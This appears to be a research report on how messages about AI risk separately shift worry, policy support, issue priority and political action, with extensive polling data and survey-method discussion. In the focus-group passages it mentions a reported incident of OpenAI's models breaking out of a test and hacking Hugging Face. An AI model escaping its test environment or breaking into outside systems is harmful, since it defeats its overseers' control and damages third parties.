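# Worry, Priority and Political Action as Separate Effects of AI Risk Messages

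## The different things a message about AI risk can change

AI risk communication is the effort to tell the public about harms that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause, from lost jobs and harm to children up to human extinction. Scientists, company heads, campaign groups and politicians take part, and pollsters and social scientists study how the public responds. A person who hears a warning may think the harm is more likely, worry about it more, favor a law against it, rank it higher among the country's problems, base a vote on it, or sign a petition, write to a politician or give money. Any of these can change without the others changing.

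Carol, an invented voter, reads an article in which a computer scientist warns that companies are building AI systems that nobody will be able to control. Before reading it, she would have put the chance of such a disaster in her lifetime at 2%, and now she would say 15%. The article has raised her risk belief, meaning how likely she thinks a harm from AI is.

Carol's concern, meaning how worried she says she is when asked, may not have changed. She also thinks a big earthquake in California is quite likely, but she doesn't worry about it. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang found a similar split in March 2024, when they had Americans read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), all three versions made readers more aware of the risk, but only the 2060 version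 significantly raised their worry about losing their jobs. The researchers suspect that readers found the nearer dates less credible.

Suppose the article does worry Carol, and she then tells a pollster that she approves of a law requiring safety tests for AI systems. Her approval is policy support, and she might have given it just as readily the day before. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages on AI risk. In the first round, participants backed six measures, including an emergency "kill switch" and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A few focus groups cannot give a national percentage, but they are enough to show that people can support regulation without that worry. Conversely, in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future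 Shrug?* (2025), Menon and Zhang pooled their three warnings and found more concern about technological unemployment but no change in support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

Carol also worries about her mother's care, the price of groceries and her son's rent. How high AI ranks among these worries is its priority, or issue salience. Jain found in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) that a quarter of registered voters think AI is likely to end humanity but leave it off their top two issues.

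If AI reached the top of Carol's list, she would join what political scientists call an issue public, the small group of people who care enough about one issue that it guides their votes and political activity. Even then, she could vote on AI only if the candidates differed on it and she knew they did.

Political action includes voting, signing petitions, contacting legislators, donating and protesting. People can also act without any of the earlier changes. For example, someone who made up her mind about AI a year ago might sign a petition because a neighbor asks her to, when nobody had asked before. Researchers distinguish persuasion, which changes what people think, from mobilization, which gets those who already agree to act.

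| Outcome | What a researcher asks or records |
|---|---|
| Risk belief | "How likely is it that AI will cause this harm?" |
| Concern | "How worried are you about it?" |
| Policy support | "Do you favor or oppose this measure?" |
| Priority | Where AI comes when people rank issues or name the country's main problem |
| Vote | Whether a candidate's position on AI changes the choice |
| Action | A signature, letter, donation or protest, either promised or recorded |

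The clearest case of one set of messages affecting such outcomes differently comes from climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries and measured four outcomes. Making climate change feel closer raised belief in it the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Stirring up negative emotion raised willingness to share climate information on social media the most, by 12.1%. For the fourth outcome, participants could work through up to eight pages of tedious number-spotting, and the researchers had a real tree planted for each page finished. No intervention increased tree planting relative to the control group, and stirring up negative emotion appeared to reduce it.

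Fatigue may explain part of that last result, since the interventions that reduced tree planting were also the longest. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the eleven interventions increased tree planting, though some still reduced it, and the mismatch between outcomes remained.

### The assumption that worry leads to action

Much advocacy on AI nonetheless treats the outcomes as stages of one process, in which worry makes people give AI higher priority, which then makes them act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) set out a careful version of this view in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They doubt that warnings of extinction can mobilize many people. They argue that campaigns about jobs, children and other harms close to home can, and that such campaigns would raise AI's salience and create "policy demand" for structural measures against AI risks. They can point to past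 public campaigns, including those on civil rights, climate and gun rights, that put their issues on the political agenda.

The argument depends on several steps all happening. Concern about a chatbot's effect on a teenager has to make AI as a whole a higher priority for people, that higher priority has to get voters and activists to act, and legislators have to respond to them. Successful campaigns show that this can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often it does.

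The next sections cover these links separately. They start with what people mean when they report worry, then turn to how high AI ranks on voters' lists, which depends heavily on how the pollster asks. They then cover the link from worry to priority and the link from priority to votes, with the US midterm elections of November 2026 as the main case for the latter. Two sections on action follow, one on how messages affect people's promises to act and one on petitions, donations and letters that researchers could count. The last topic is the link from public priority to policy, including whether policy change depends on public priority.

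### How a survey experiment works

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly give people different messages, or none, and compare their answers. Suppose 2,000 people take an online survey, and a computer randomly assigns 1,000 of them to read Carol's article. The other 1,000, the control group, go straight to the questions. Because the assignment is random, the two groups start out alike on average in age, party, income and temperament, and even in traits that nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the article must have caused the difference.

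Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people in the control group favor a licensing law for AI, compared with 660 of the 1,000 who read an article about AI risk. The treatment effect, which is the average difference between those who got the message and those who did not, is 66% minus 60%, or 6 percentage points. Headlines may instead report a 10% increase, because 660 is 10% more than 600. The effect is a net figure, so the article could have won over 100 people and put off 40. It is also uncertain because of chance. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to about 10 points. With only 100 people in each group, it would run from about minus 7 to plus 19, too wide to show whether the article raised or lowered support.

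Worry comes in degrees, so researchers often report effects on it in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. If the control group averages 50 on a 100-point worry scale and people who read the message average 55, the effect is 5 points. That is a larger effect when scores vary little than when they vary a lot. With a standard deviation of 25 points, it is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2 standard deviations. The average reader is then more worried than about 58% of the control group, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Effects in standard deviations can't be compared directly with effects in percentage points, so it is easy to misjudge which of two outcomes moved more.

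*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, with a promise to protect workers. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. When 2,991 of the participants were surveyed again about two months later, the effect on policy views had gone. Most survey experiments measure responses minutes after the message, so they cannot detect such fading.

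Battiston and colleagues had also preregistered the study, meaning that they filed their design in a public registry in advance. This makes it harder to pick out chance results afterwards. A survey with three countries, several messages and a dozen outcomes allows scores of comparisons, and about one in twenty will look significant by the usual standard even if the messages have no effect. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used preregistration to test a surprising result. In their first experiment, on chatbots that argued for causes such as nuclear disarmament, the chatbots' effects on attitudes were unrelated to their effects on signing petitions. The researchers then preregistered that analysis for a second experiment and got the same result.

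Even a large change is hard to interpret without a control group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a talk and discussion at Harvard, where the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI, if developers proceed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The talk probably caused much of the increase. But the people in the room had chosen to attend, they started from a very high estimate, and they may have felt they were expected to give a higher number after an hour on the subject. The Engagious focus groups have a similar problem. Between rounds, the firm replaced warnings from AI company leaders with the story of OpenAI's models breaking out of a test and hacking the company Hugging Face, and it reported a sizable persuasive effect. But it tested the new script on new groups, so it cannot separate the script's effect from differences between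 the participants.

### Promises and acts

Some outcomes are stated willingness (what people say they would do), and others are observed behavior (what the researcher records them doing). In the study by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of people said they intended to sign a petition on Change.org, and around 3% signed it.

Insincerity explains only part of that gap. The polling company would not let the researchers put the link next to the question, so it came at the end of the survey, when people were ready to leave. Hackenburg and colleagues put the petition in a pop-up window inside their survey, but they counted a signature only when a participant had entered a name and an email address, agreed to receive updates and clicked the final button. A few extra clicks can determine how many people do what they said they would, which is one reason rates from different studies are seldom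 directly comparable.

A message that strengthens intentions tends to change behavior too, but by less. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) pooled 47 experiments that had raised people's intention to do something. On average, intention rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior changed by 0.36 standard deviations.

### Worried people and worrying messages

Suppose a poll finds that 30% of people who worry a lot about AI have signed a petition on it, compared with 10% of everyone else. This doesn't show that spreading worry would triple the signatures. People who follow politics closely may both worry more and sign more, even if worry itself has no effect on signing. People may also sign at a friend's request, then read about AI and become worried. Statistical adjustment can account only for traits the pollster measured, such as education or party. *The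 Intention-Behavior Gap* notes that how well something predicts behavior across people does not indicate how much behavior would change if someone manipulated it.

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) reports both a comparison between people with different views of AI and experiments on messages. Among 37,079 people in 38 European countries, those who saw AI as replacing jobs engaged less in politics around technology than those who saw it as creating them. In experiments with about 1,200 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States, those who read that AI replaces jobs were less willing to engage politically with AI's development than those who read that it creates them. The messages' effect was in the same direction as the difference between people, and it was the opposite of what a campaigner would hope for. Because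 the experiments compared two messages with each other, the gap could come from the bleak message discouraging people, the hopeful one encouraging them, or both.

*Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (2014) pooled experiments in which a message had made a risk seem likelier, graver or more frightening. Intentions rose by 0.31 standard deviations and behavior changed by 0.23. Both effects were larger when people also came to believe that the recommended act would work and that they could carry it out. In politics the matching belief is political efficacy, a person's sense that her own action, or her group's, can make a difference. The messages caused these changes, but the figures probably overstate the effect of an average warning, because the review included only experiments in which the message had already raised the sense of risk. Much of this research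 also concerns health, where people can protect themselves by acting alone, whereas a member of the public cannot make an AI system safe by changing her own habits.

### What "AI risk" covers

Carol's article was about losing control of AI, but another voter's might have been about layoffs, a chatbot that harmed a child, or criminals using AI to attack a power grid. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) separates accounts of long-term doom from accounts of damage already under way, and its title states the finding. Most polls are less specific. The main question in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) is about the speed of AI in general, so someone who answers "too fast" may be thinking of any of these harms. About eight in ten people in that poll wanted the US government to prioritize protecting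 workers and keeping AI under human control. Despite the word "prioritize", these answers measure policy support, because nobody had to put AI ahead of health care or prices.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to separating the harms. Its pollsters found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, and that people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. The experiments also covered different harms. Menon and Zhang warned of lost jobs, as did Battiston and colleagues, while the Harvard audience heard about extinction. A null result for one of these fears is weak evidence about the others.

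## What people mean when they say they are worried about AI

In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those surveyed, 38% said they were very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned and 11% not at all. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) took the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. This must be right in a weak sense, because people who thought the threat impossible would have little to be concerned about. But Quinnipiac did not ask how likely the threat was, and a parent who puts the chance at one in a hundred can honestly answer "very concerned".

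People can also believe a risk is high without being concerned about it, as with Carol and earthquakes. Dennis, an invented retiree of 81, thinks AI will probably wipe out humanity within fifty years. He tells the pollster that he isn't concerned, because he will be dead by then and can't do anything about it. If he still pays into his granddaughter's college fund, he may not really believe this, but the poll records only his answer. Jain's quarter of voters, who think AI is likely to end humanity but leave it off their top two issues, may not be like Dennis. Many of them may worry a great deal about AI but worry more about everyday problems such as rent.

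People can be very worried about AI and still oppose a policy to regulate it. Rosa, also invented, runs a small software firm and is very worried about criminals using AI to break into her clients' systems. She opposes a federal licensing law for AI because she expects the biggest companies to write the rules and the small ones to be overwhelmed by paperwork. Her suspicion is common. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 43% thought industry-drafted regulations mainly benefit the companies, while 9% thought they mainly protect the public. Yet 80% supported federal authority to block a risky system. Rosa might support that too, so her opposition to licensing doesn't mean she opposes regulation in general.

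### How many people are worried, and since when

The most reliable figures come from polls that recruit respondents at random, for example by calling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses. Panels that anyone can join may give very inaccurate results. Roser cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked a random sample the same question and got 3%.

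The figures in the table below come from four pollsters that sampled at random in 2026: Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the two waves in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Quinnipiac's September poll, whose dates and sample appear in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

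| Pollster, dates and sample | Question, in brief | Closest to | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 22–28, 3,488 adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | Concern | 52% more concerned, 37% both, 9% more excited |
| Gallup, May 4–11, 3,270 adults | Does AI do more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts? | Risk belief | 39% more harm, 52% equal, 9% more good |
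| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February 17–March 20, 1,330 adults; June 16–July 19, 1,320 adults | Will AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years be positive, negative or equal? | Risk belief | Negative: 42%, then 39%. Positive: 17%, then 18% |
| Same two waves | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Policy support | Too little: 65%, then 68% |
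| Quinnipiac University, September 24–27, 1,202 adults | Will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? | Risk belief | 53% more harm, 34% more good |
| Same poll | How important is it that the US establish guardrails for AI? | Policy support | 91% important, including 74% very important |
| Same poll | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Policy support | 86% support, 9% oppose |

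Pew Research Center has the longest polling record. The share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. But among adults under 30, the share kept climbing, from 31% in 2021 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026.

Other pollsters found a sharper change over the past year. The share of people telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share telling Quinnipiac they expect AI to harm their daily lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%. Part of the difference may come from how the questions are worded, since someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2025 and is now badly frightened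 would give Pew the same answer in both years.

Quinnipiac polled in March and September, before and after the July break-in at Hugging Face. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life went from 55% to 53%, a change within the margin of error. A scare about AI agents might still have raised fears for human survival, which that question does not cover.

Support for regulation has grown slowly, if at all. Annenberg's rise from 65% to 68% could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2-point fall to a 7-point rise. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less.

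### Worry for the country and worry for oneself

People who say they are worried about AI and jobs are often worried about other people's jobs. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports a March 11, 2026 survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests political messages for Democrats. Of those surveyed, 79% were concerned that young people would find fewer openings because of AI, and 77% were concerned that AI would eliminate whole industries faster than new ones appear. Fewer, 56%, were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI in the next year.

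The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a wider gap. In its summer wave, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment, but in the spring only 29% of adults worried about losing their own job or hours to it. The gap was narrower among people with jobs, 41% of whom were worried. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported a similar pattern. Of 1,001 registered voters surveyed in April, 56% thought AI hurts job creation, but only 30% thought it hurts their own lives, and 43% thought it made no difference to them.

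The fear about human survival is also mixed. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people misusing AI and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Someone who pictures a terrorist with an AI-designed virus and someone who pictures a machine out of control can both answer "very concerned" but may want quite different laws.

### Why the numbers run high

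These questions all bring up AI, often to people who weren't thinking about it. Blue Rose's survey gives an idea of how that affects answers. In it, 56% were concerned about a family member losing a job because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about a family member losing a job at all. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the first figure should not be higher than the second. Naming AI probably called a vivid cause to mind. Blue Rose recruited through online panels, so its exact percentages may be off, but any such error should affect both questions about equally.

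Some evidence suggests that leading wording matters less than one might think. YouGov asked about AI ending the human race in a poll that had already mentioned a pause in AI development and fears of "profound risks". It then ran a new poll without that lead-in, reworded so that respondents didn't have to accept that AI could end humanity. The results were almost identical, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned in the second poll. Both polls mentioned extinction to respondents, so they cannot show how many had thought about it before.

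The list of possible answers matters more. Quinnipiac offered no middle option between more harm and more good, and 34% expected more good. Gallup offered "equal amounts" as an option, and only 9% chose more good. The share choosing more harm was also lower at Gallup, but by much less. Blue Rose found the same pattern in January 2026, when it asked 8,559 people about AI in two ways. Pessimists made up 39% on one question and 41% on the other, while optimists made up 18% and 44%. Pessimism about AI seems firmer than optimism, which often turns into "both" or "not sure" when pollsters offer those answers.

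Respondents also give up nothing by answering a poll. Quinnipiac did mention a drawback of safety standards, slower development, but respondents could reasonably assume that it would fall on AI companies. Blue Rose asked for a harder choice between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limits tech companies' profits, and encouraging companies to outcompete the rest of the world, even if this eliminates American jobs. 58% chose helping workers, 20% chose encouraging companies, and 22% were unsure. The majority for helping workers was much smaller than the 86% who favored safety standards.

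Questions about worry don't make respondents choose between issues. A person can tell a pollster that she is very worried about AI, crime and the climate, because her answer on one doesn't limit her answers on the others. Respondents to the AP-NORC poll could call both human control and innovation very important, though a safety rule might slow innovation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) made 1,007 likely voters choose between policies, and they picked mandatory safety standards over every alternative. The institute campaigns for such standards, and its alternatives were all AI policies, so the result shows which AI policy people prefer but not how much they care about having one.

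Finally, some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser showed this in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of a similar group agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. So at least 17% of people must have been ready to agree with either statement. A question that offers "too little", "too much" and "about right" gives such people nothing to agree with. Annenberg's 68% is therefore probably a better estimate than Quinnipiac's 91% for guardrails of how many Americans want more regulation, though the two questions differ in other ways too.

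### Opinions formed on the spot

The American political scientist Philip Converse suspected that many survey answers do not express an opinion. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he used interviews in which researchers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 expected by chance. A simple model would produce this figure if 6 of the 20 held a firm opinion and always repeated it, while the other 14 answered at random and 7 of them matched their earlier answer by chance.

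One question that fit this model especially well asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Respondents' 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have been the worse predictor. Converse concluded that most respondents had no opinion on the matter and made one up for the interviewer.

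Random answers cannot explain figures as lopsided as Quinnipiac's, though they might be expected in polls about AI, since it is technical and new and few people have ever had to take a position on it. If some respondents had chosen at random whether to support safety standards, about half of them would have opposed the standards. Only 9% of the sample did, so at most about 18% can have answered at random.

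People can make up an answer on the spot and still lean heavily one way. John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people have many half-formed and conflicting thoughts about an issue, and answer from whichever come to mind first. "Independent safety standards" might bring to mind crash tests and drug trials, which few people dislike. A question about federal paperwork that lets China get ahead might bring up different thoughts. On this view, the 86% is evidence that a large majority want testing when they think of AI as a matter of product safety. It doesn't measure how many would still want it after a month of advertisements about China.

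In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Christopher Achen argued that much of the instability Converse found in people's answers came from vague questions, which even a person with a settled view may answer differently on different days. Once Achen corrected for this error, opinions looked far more stable. Such errors also tend to cancel out across a large sample, so a national percentage can be steady even when individual answers are not.

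The Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2026 survey can be used to test whether opinions about AI are stable, because 1,241 people answered both waves, about four months apart. The correlation between their answers on AI's future impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same relative positions and 0 that the spring answer was no guide to the summer one. Converse's policy questions mostly gave correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but his interviews were two years apart, which gave opinions more time to change, and Annenberg's figure leaves out 152 people who gave no usable answer in one wave or the other. A better comparison is with a factual question in the same survey, how often people had used AI in the past month, where the correlation was 0.66. People's opinions of AI's future were almost as consistent as their reports of their own habits, which would be unlikely if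 they were answering at random.

### What goes along with worry

If people favored regulation because they expected harm from AI, the groups that expect the most harm should favor it the most. Annenberg's summer survey wave allows a rough check.

| Group | Expect a negative impact on the US | Think the government has done too little to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 47% | 74% |
| Ages 65 and over | 30% | 70% |
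| Did not use AI in the past month | 54% | 71% |
| Used AI many times or almost daily | 29% | 63% |
| Democrats | 41% | 80% |
| Republicans | 36% | 58% |

Expected harm from AI differs widely by age and AI use, but policy support differs only a little. Democrats and Republicans are only 5 points apart on expected harm but 22 points apart on regulation, probably because they disagree about government more than about AI. Among all American adults, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 39% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. So at least 29% wanted more regulation without expecting a negative impact. These are comparisons between groups, and worry and policy views could be more closely linked within individuals.

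For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 how concerned they were, on a scale from 1 to 7, about eight possible results of AI, from faked election videos to robots caring for the elderly. People were more concerned if they thought scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI applications. Each extra point of agreement with that view, also on a 7-point scale, was associated with 0.22 points more concern, after adjusting for factors such as gender, education and party. The link is weak and could run in either direction.

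Concern did not differ by party in that 2024 survey. By 2026 it did, but the size of the gap depends on the question. Roser reports Pew's finding that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

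The link between hearing about AI and worrying about it depends on which groups are compared. In Annenberg's summer wave, 89% of adults under 30 had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 69% of those 65 and over, and the younger adults were more negative about it. Frequent users had also heard more than non-users, 91% against 53%, but they were much less negative. People may hear about AI mainly from headlines or mainly from using it, and the survey did not separate the two. It also does not show whether worried people seek out news about AI.

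People who use AI worry less. Palm and colleagues found that use of tools such as ChatGPT was associated with 0.26 points less concern and 0.86 points more support for developing AI. People who like AI are more likely to try it, so this association doesn't show that using the tools reduces worry. Worry has not kept the public from using AI. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 72% of adults have now used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, while Pew's measure of concern barely moved over the same period. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

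## How high voters rank AI, and why the answer depends on the question

Pollsters have to ask people to compare issues to learn how high AI ranks, and questions about worry don't do that. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 likely voters answered both kinds of question. 43% thought AI would be more harmful than helpful for humanity, and 4% put it among the two biggest issues facing the country. Even if all of the 4% came from the 43%, about nine in ten of those who expected harm chose two other issues.

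According to EconoTimes, AP-NORC found in October that 35% of adults named AI among the most important issues in their vote. That is almost nine times Echelon's figure. Priorities are unlikely to have changed that much in four months, so most of the difference probably comes from how the two pollsters asked the question.

### What "important" can mean

Issue salience is how important a person considers an issue compared with other issues, but pollsters ask about several kinds of importance under that name. Suppose a pollster calls Rosa, the owner of the small software firm, and asks what political issue is on her mind. She says the Iran war, because she heard about it on the radio that morning. Asked which issue matters most to her personally, she says criminals using AI, since one break-in could ruin her firm. She thinks the country's main problem is the cost of living, which hurts far more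 people than hacking does. Health care will decide her vote for Congress, because the two candidates in her district disagree about it but sound alike on AI.

Rosa's four answers are consistent, but only one of them would make her an AI voter. Which issues come to mind depends heavily on the week's news. The personal importance of an issue changes more slowly, and it is closest to what defines an issue public.

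Most long-running polls ask about the country, and the best known is Gallup's most-important-problem question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist, argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005) that this question mixes how important an issue is with how much of a problem it is at the moment. Clean drinking water is very important to everyone, but people in a town with safe water wouldn't name it as the most important problem. If the water became unsafe, they would, though water would be no more important than before. Wlezien found that changes over time in answers about the economy and foreign affairs mostly reflected changes in how bad conditions were. A rise in the share of people who name an issue is therefore weak evidence that they have come to care more about it.

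Recent polls fit this argument. For AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), pollsters asked 1,146 adults in December 2025 to list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in the coming year. Only 4% mentioned abortion or women's rights, down from 16% a year before. In 2020, before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, the figure was 2%. The court's decision probably made a subject people already cared about seem urgent, and then other problems came to seem more urgent. It is unlikely that one American in eight stopped caring about abortion during 2025. The Iran war rose and fell as a priority over a shorter time. Napolitan News Service (2026) reported in April that the war had been voters' most common answer for several weeks, until the economy returned to first place with 29%.

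Applied to AI, Wlezien's argument means that the most-important-problem question misses two kinds of people. Some think AI will transform the country and are happy about it, so they have no problem to report. Others expect a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Someone who thinks AI might get out of control in 2045, and knows that groceries cost too much now, would accurately answer "groceries" when asked about the country's main problem today.

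Some pollsters ask about the most important "issue" rather than the most important "problem". *Distinguishing Between Most Important Problems and Issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) compared the two wordings in Britain and found that people gave much the same answers to both. Echelon asks about the "biggest issue facing the country today", so Carol would probably name groceries in its poll too.

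### Asking people to name an issue in their own words

Pew Research Center asked half of the sample in its *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) an open question, with no list of answers, about the single issue they most wanted their district's candidates for Congress to discuss before the election. The economy came first with 27%, and 2% gave an answer about technology or AI. The remaining answers included 27% who gave no answer or didn't know.

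People can only name issues that come to mind in the few seconds they spend on the question, so this format favors issues in the news or the household budget. New issues can still appear in the answers. When Pew asked registered voters nearly the same question by telephone in August 2006, fewer than 1% said guns. In June 2018, four months after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, 8% did. Over the same period, the share who said gas prices fell from 12% to 1%.

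The pollster then has to sort thousands of typed answers into categories, which can hide some of the concern about AI. "My company is replacing us with software" may be counted under "jobs", and a complaint that electricity bills have gone up since a data center opened nearby may be counted under "cost of living". Blue Rose Research concluded from its surveys that voters see the cost of living and the rise of AI as one threat. If so, an AI category will mainly capture people who use the word. The published categories in Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) include climate, with 1%, but not AI. Anyone who answered "AI" is presumably in the 6% marked "other", unless Napolitan's coders put the answer under another heading.

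Letting people name several issues helps second-tier ones, though it hasn't yet made AI prominent. AP-NORC accepted up to five answers per person, and 44% of adults mentioned immigration and 41% health care. AI was not among the main results AP-NORC reported.

### Asking people to choose from a list

The other half of Pew's July sample answered the same question but chose from a list of five issues, with space to write in another. Because the samples and dates match, the differences between the two columns show the effect of the list.

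| Issue | Own words (1,793 adults) | From a list (1,761 adults) |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 27% | 47% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
| Health care | 4% | 19% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% |
| Education | 1% | 5% |
| Technology or AI | 2% | Not on the list |
| No answer | 27% | 2% |

Health care got almost five times as many votes when people chose from a list on the screen as when they answered an open question. Corruption, government reform and Donald Trump together drew 11% of the open answers, but they were not on the list, and their share fell to 3% when people had to write them in. AI was not on the list either, and at most 3% of people can have written it in, because miscellaneous answers totaled 3%.

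Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott showed how strong this effect can be in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987). They asked one group an open question about the most important problem facing the country. They asked a second group to choose from four problems that people rarely named unprompted (the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution) or name a different one. About 2% of the first group named any of the four, compared with 60% of the second. A poll that put AI on a short list of minor issues could probably make it rank surprisingly high in the same way.

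Echelon's list doesn't have this flaw. It contains 16 issues in random order, including AI and the cost of living. Its 4% is therefore a better test than Pew's 2% of how AI ranks when people are reminded of it, and it is still low. In June, 1% of respondents put AI first, or about ten people out of 1,012. That is too few to break down by age, party or anything else, so a pollster who wanted to study them would have to pool many surveys.

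Each respondent picks exactly two issues, so Echelon's combined column adds up to 200%, and an issue can gain only if another loses. AI's 4% is level with taxes and drug abuse, and above abortion, gun rights and education at 2% each. Candidates have campaigned on abortion and guns for decades, so a low place on this list doesn't mean an issue has no political force. The question measures how many people put an issue in their top two, not how strongly they feel about it.

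### Asking people to rate each issue separately

In a rating question, people rate the importance of each issue separately, with no limit on how many they call important. In October, AP-NORC found that 85% of adults rated the economy among the most important issues in their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI. These figures add up to 337%, so the average adult gave that rating to more than three of the five issues.

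An issue that almost everyone ranks third can do well in one poll and be missing from another. If 100 voters all consider the cost of living, health care and AI very important, in that order, all of them will name AI when asked which issues are very important to them, but none will when asked for their top two. Real voters are more varied, but many may rank AI about third.

Ratings also depend on how strict the top category is. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy "very important" to their midterm vote, close to AP-NORC's 85%. Gallup counted only people who called an issue "extremely important", and 47% said this of the Iran war. AP-NORC's figure for the war was 64% in the same month, though AP-NORC surveyed all adults and Gallup surveyed registered voters.

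General discontent can lead voters to rate every issue as more important. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) describes Gallup's October list, in which the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest. Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. Democrats may have cared more about nearly every subject, but angry voters whose party is out of power may also just choose the highest rating more often. AI's rating could rise for the same reason, without AI gaining on any other issue.

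Journalists sometimes report ratings as if they were rankings. In March 2026, more than six in ten Americans told Gallup that they worried "a great deal" about health care, and about half said the same about the economy, inflation and federal spending. The Washington Examiner's *Healthcare overtakes economy as top voter worry in Gallup poll* (2026) reported that 80% of Democrats called health care their "No. 1 concern". That figure is almost certainly the share of Democrats who worried about health care a great deal, even if they worried more about something else. If journalists treat AP-NORC's 35% the same way, a third of the country will seem to be basing its vote on AI.

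### Asking people to compare a few issues at a time

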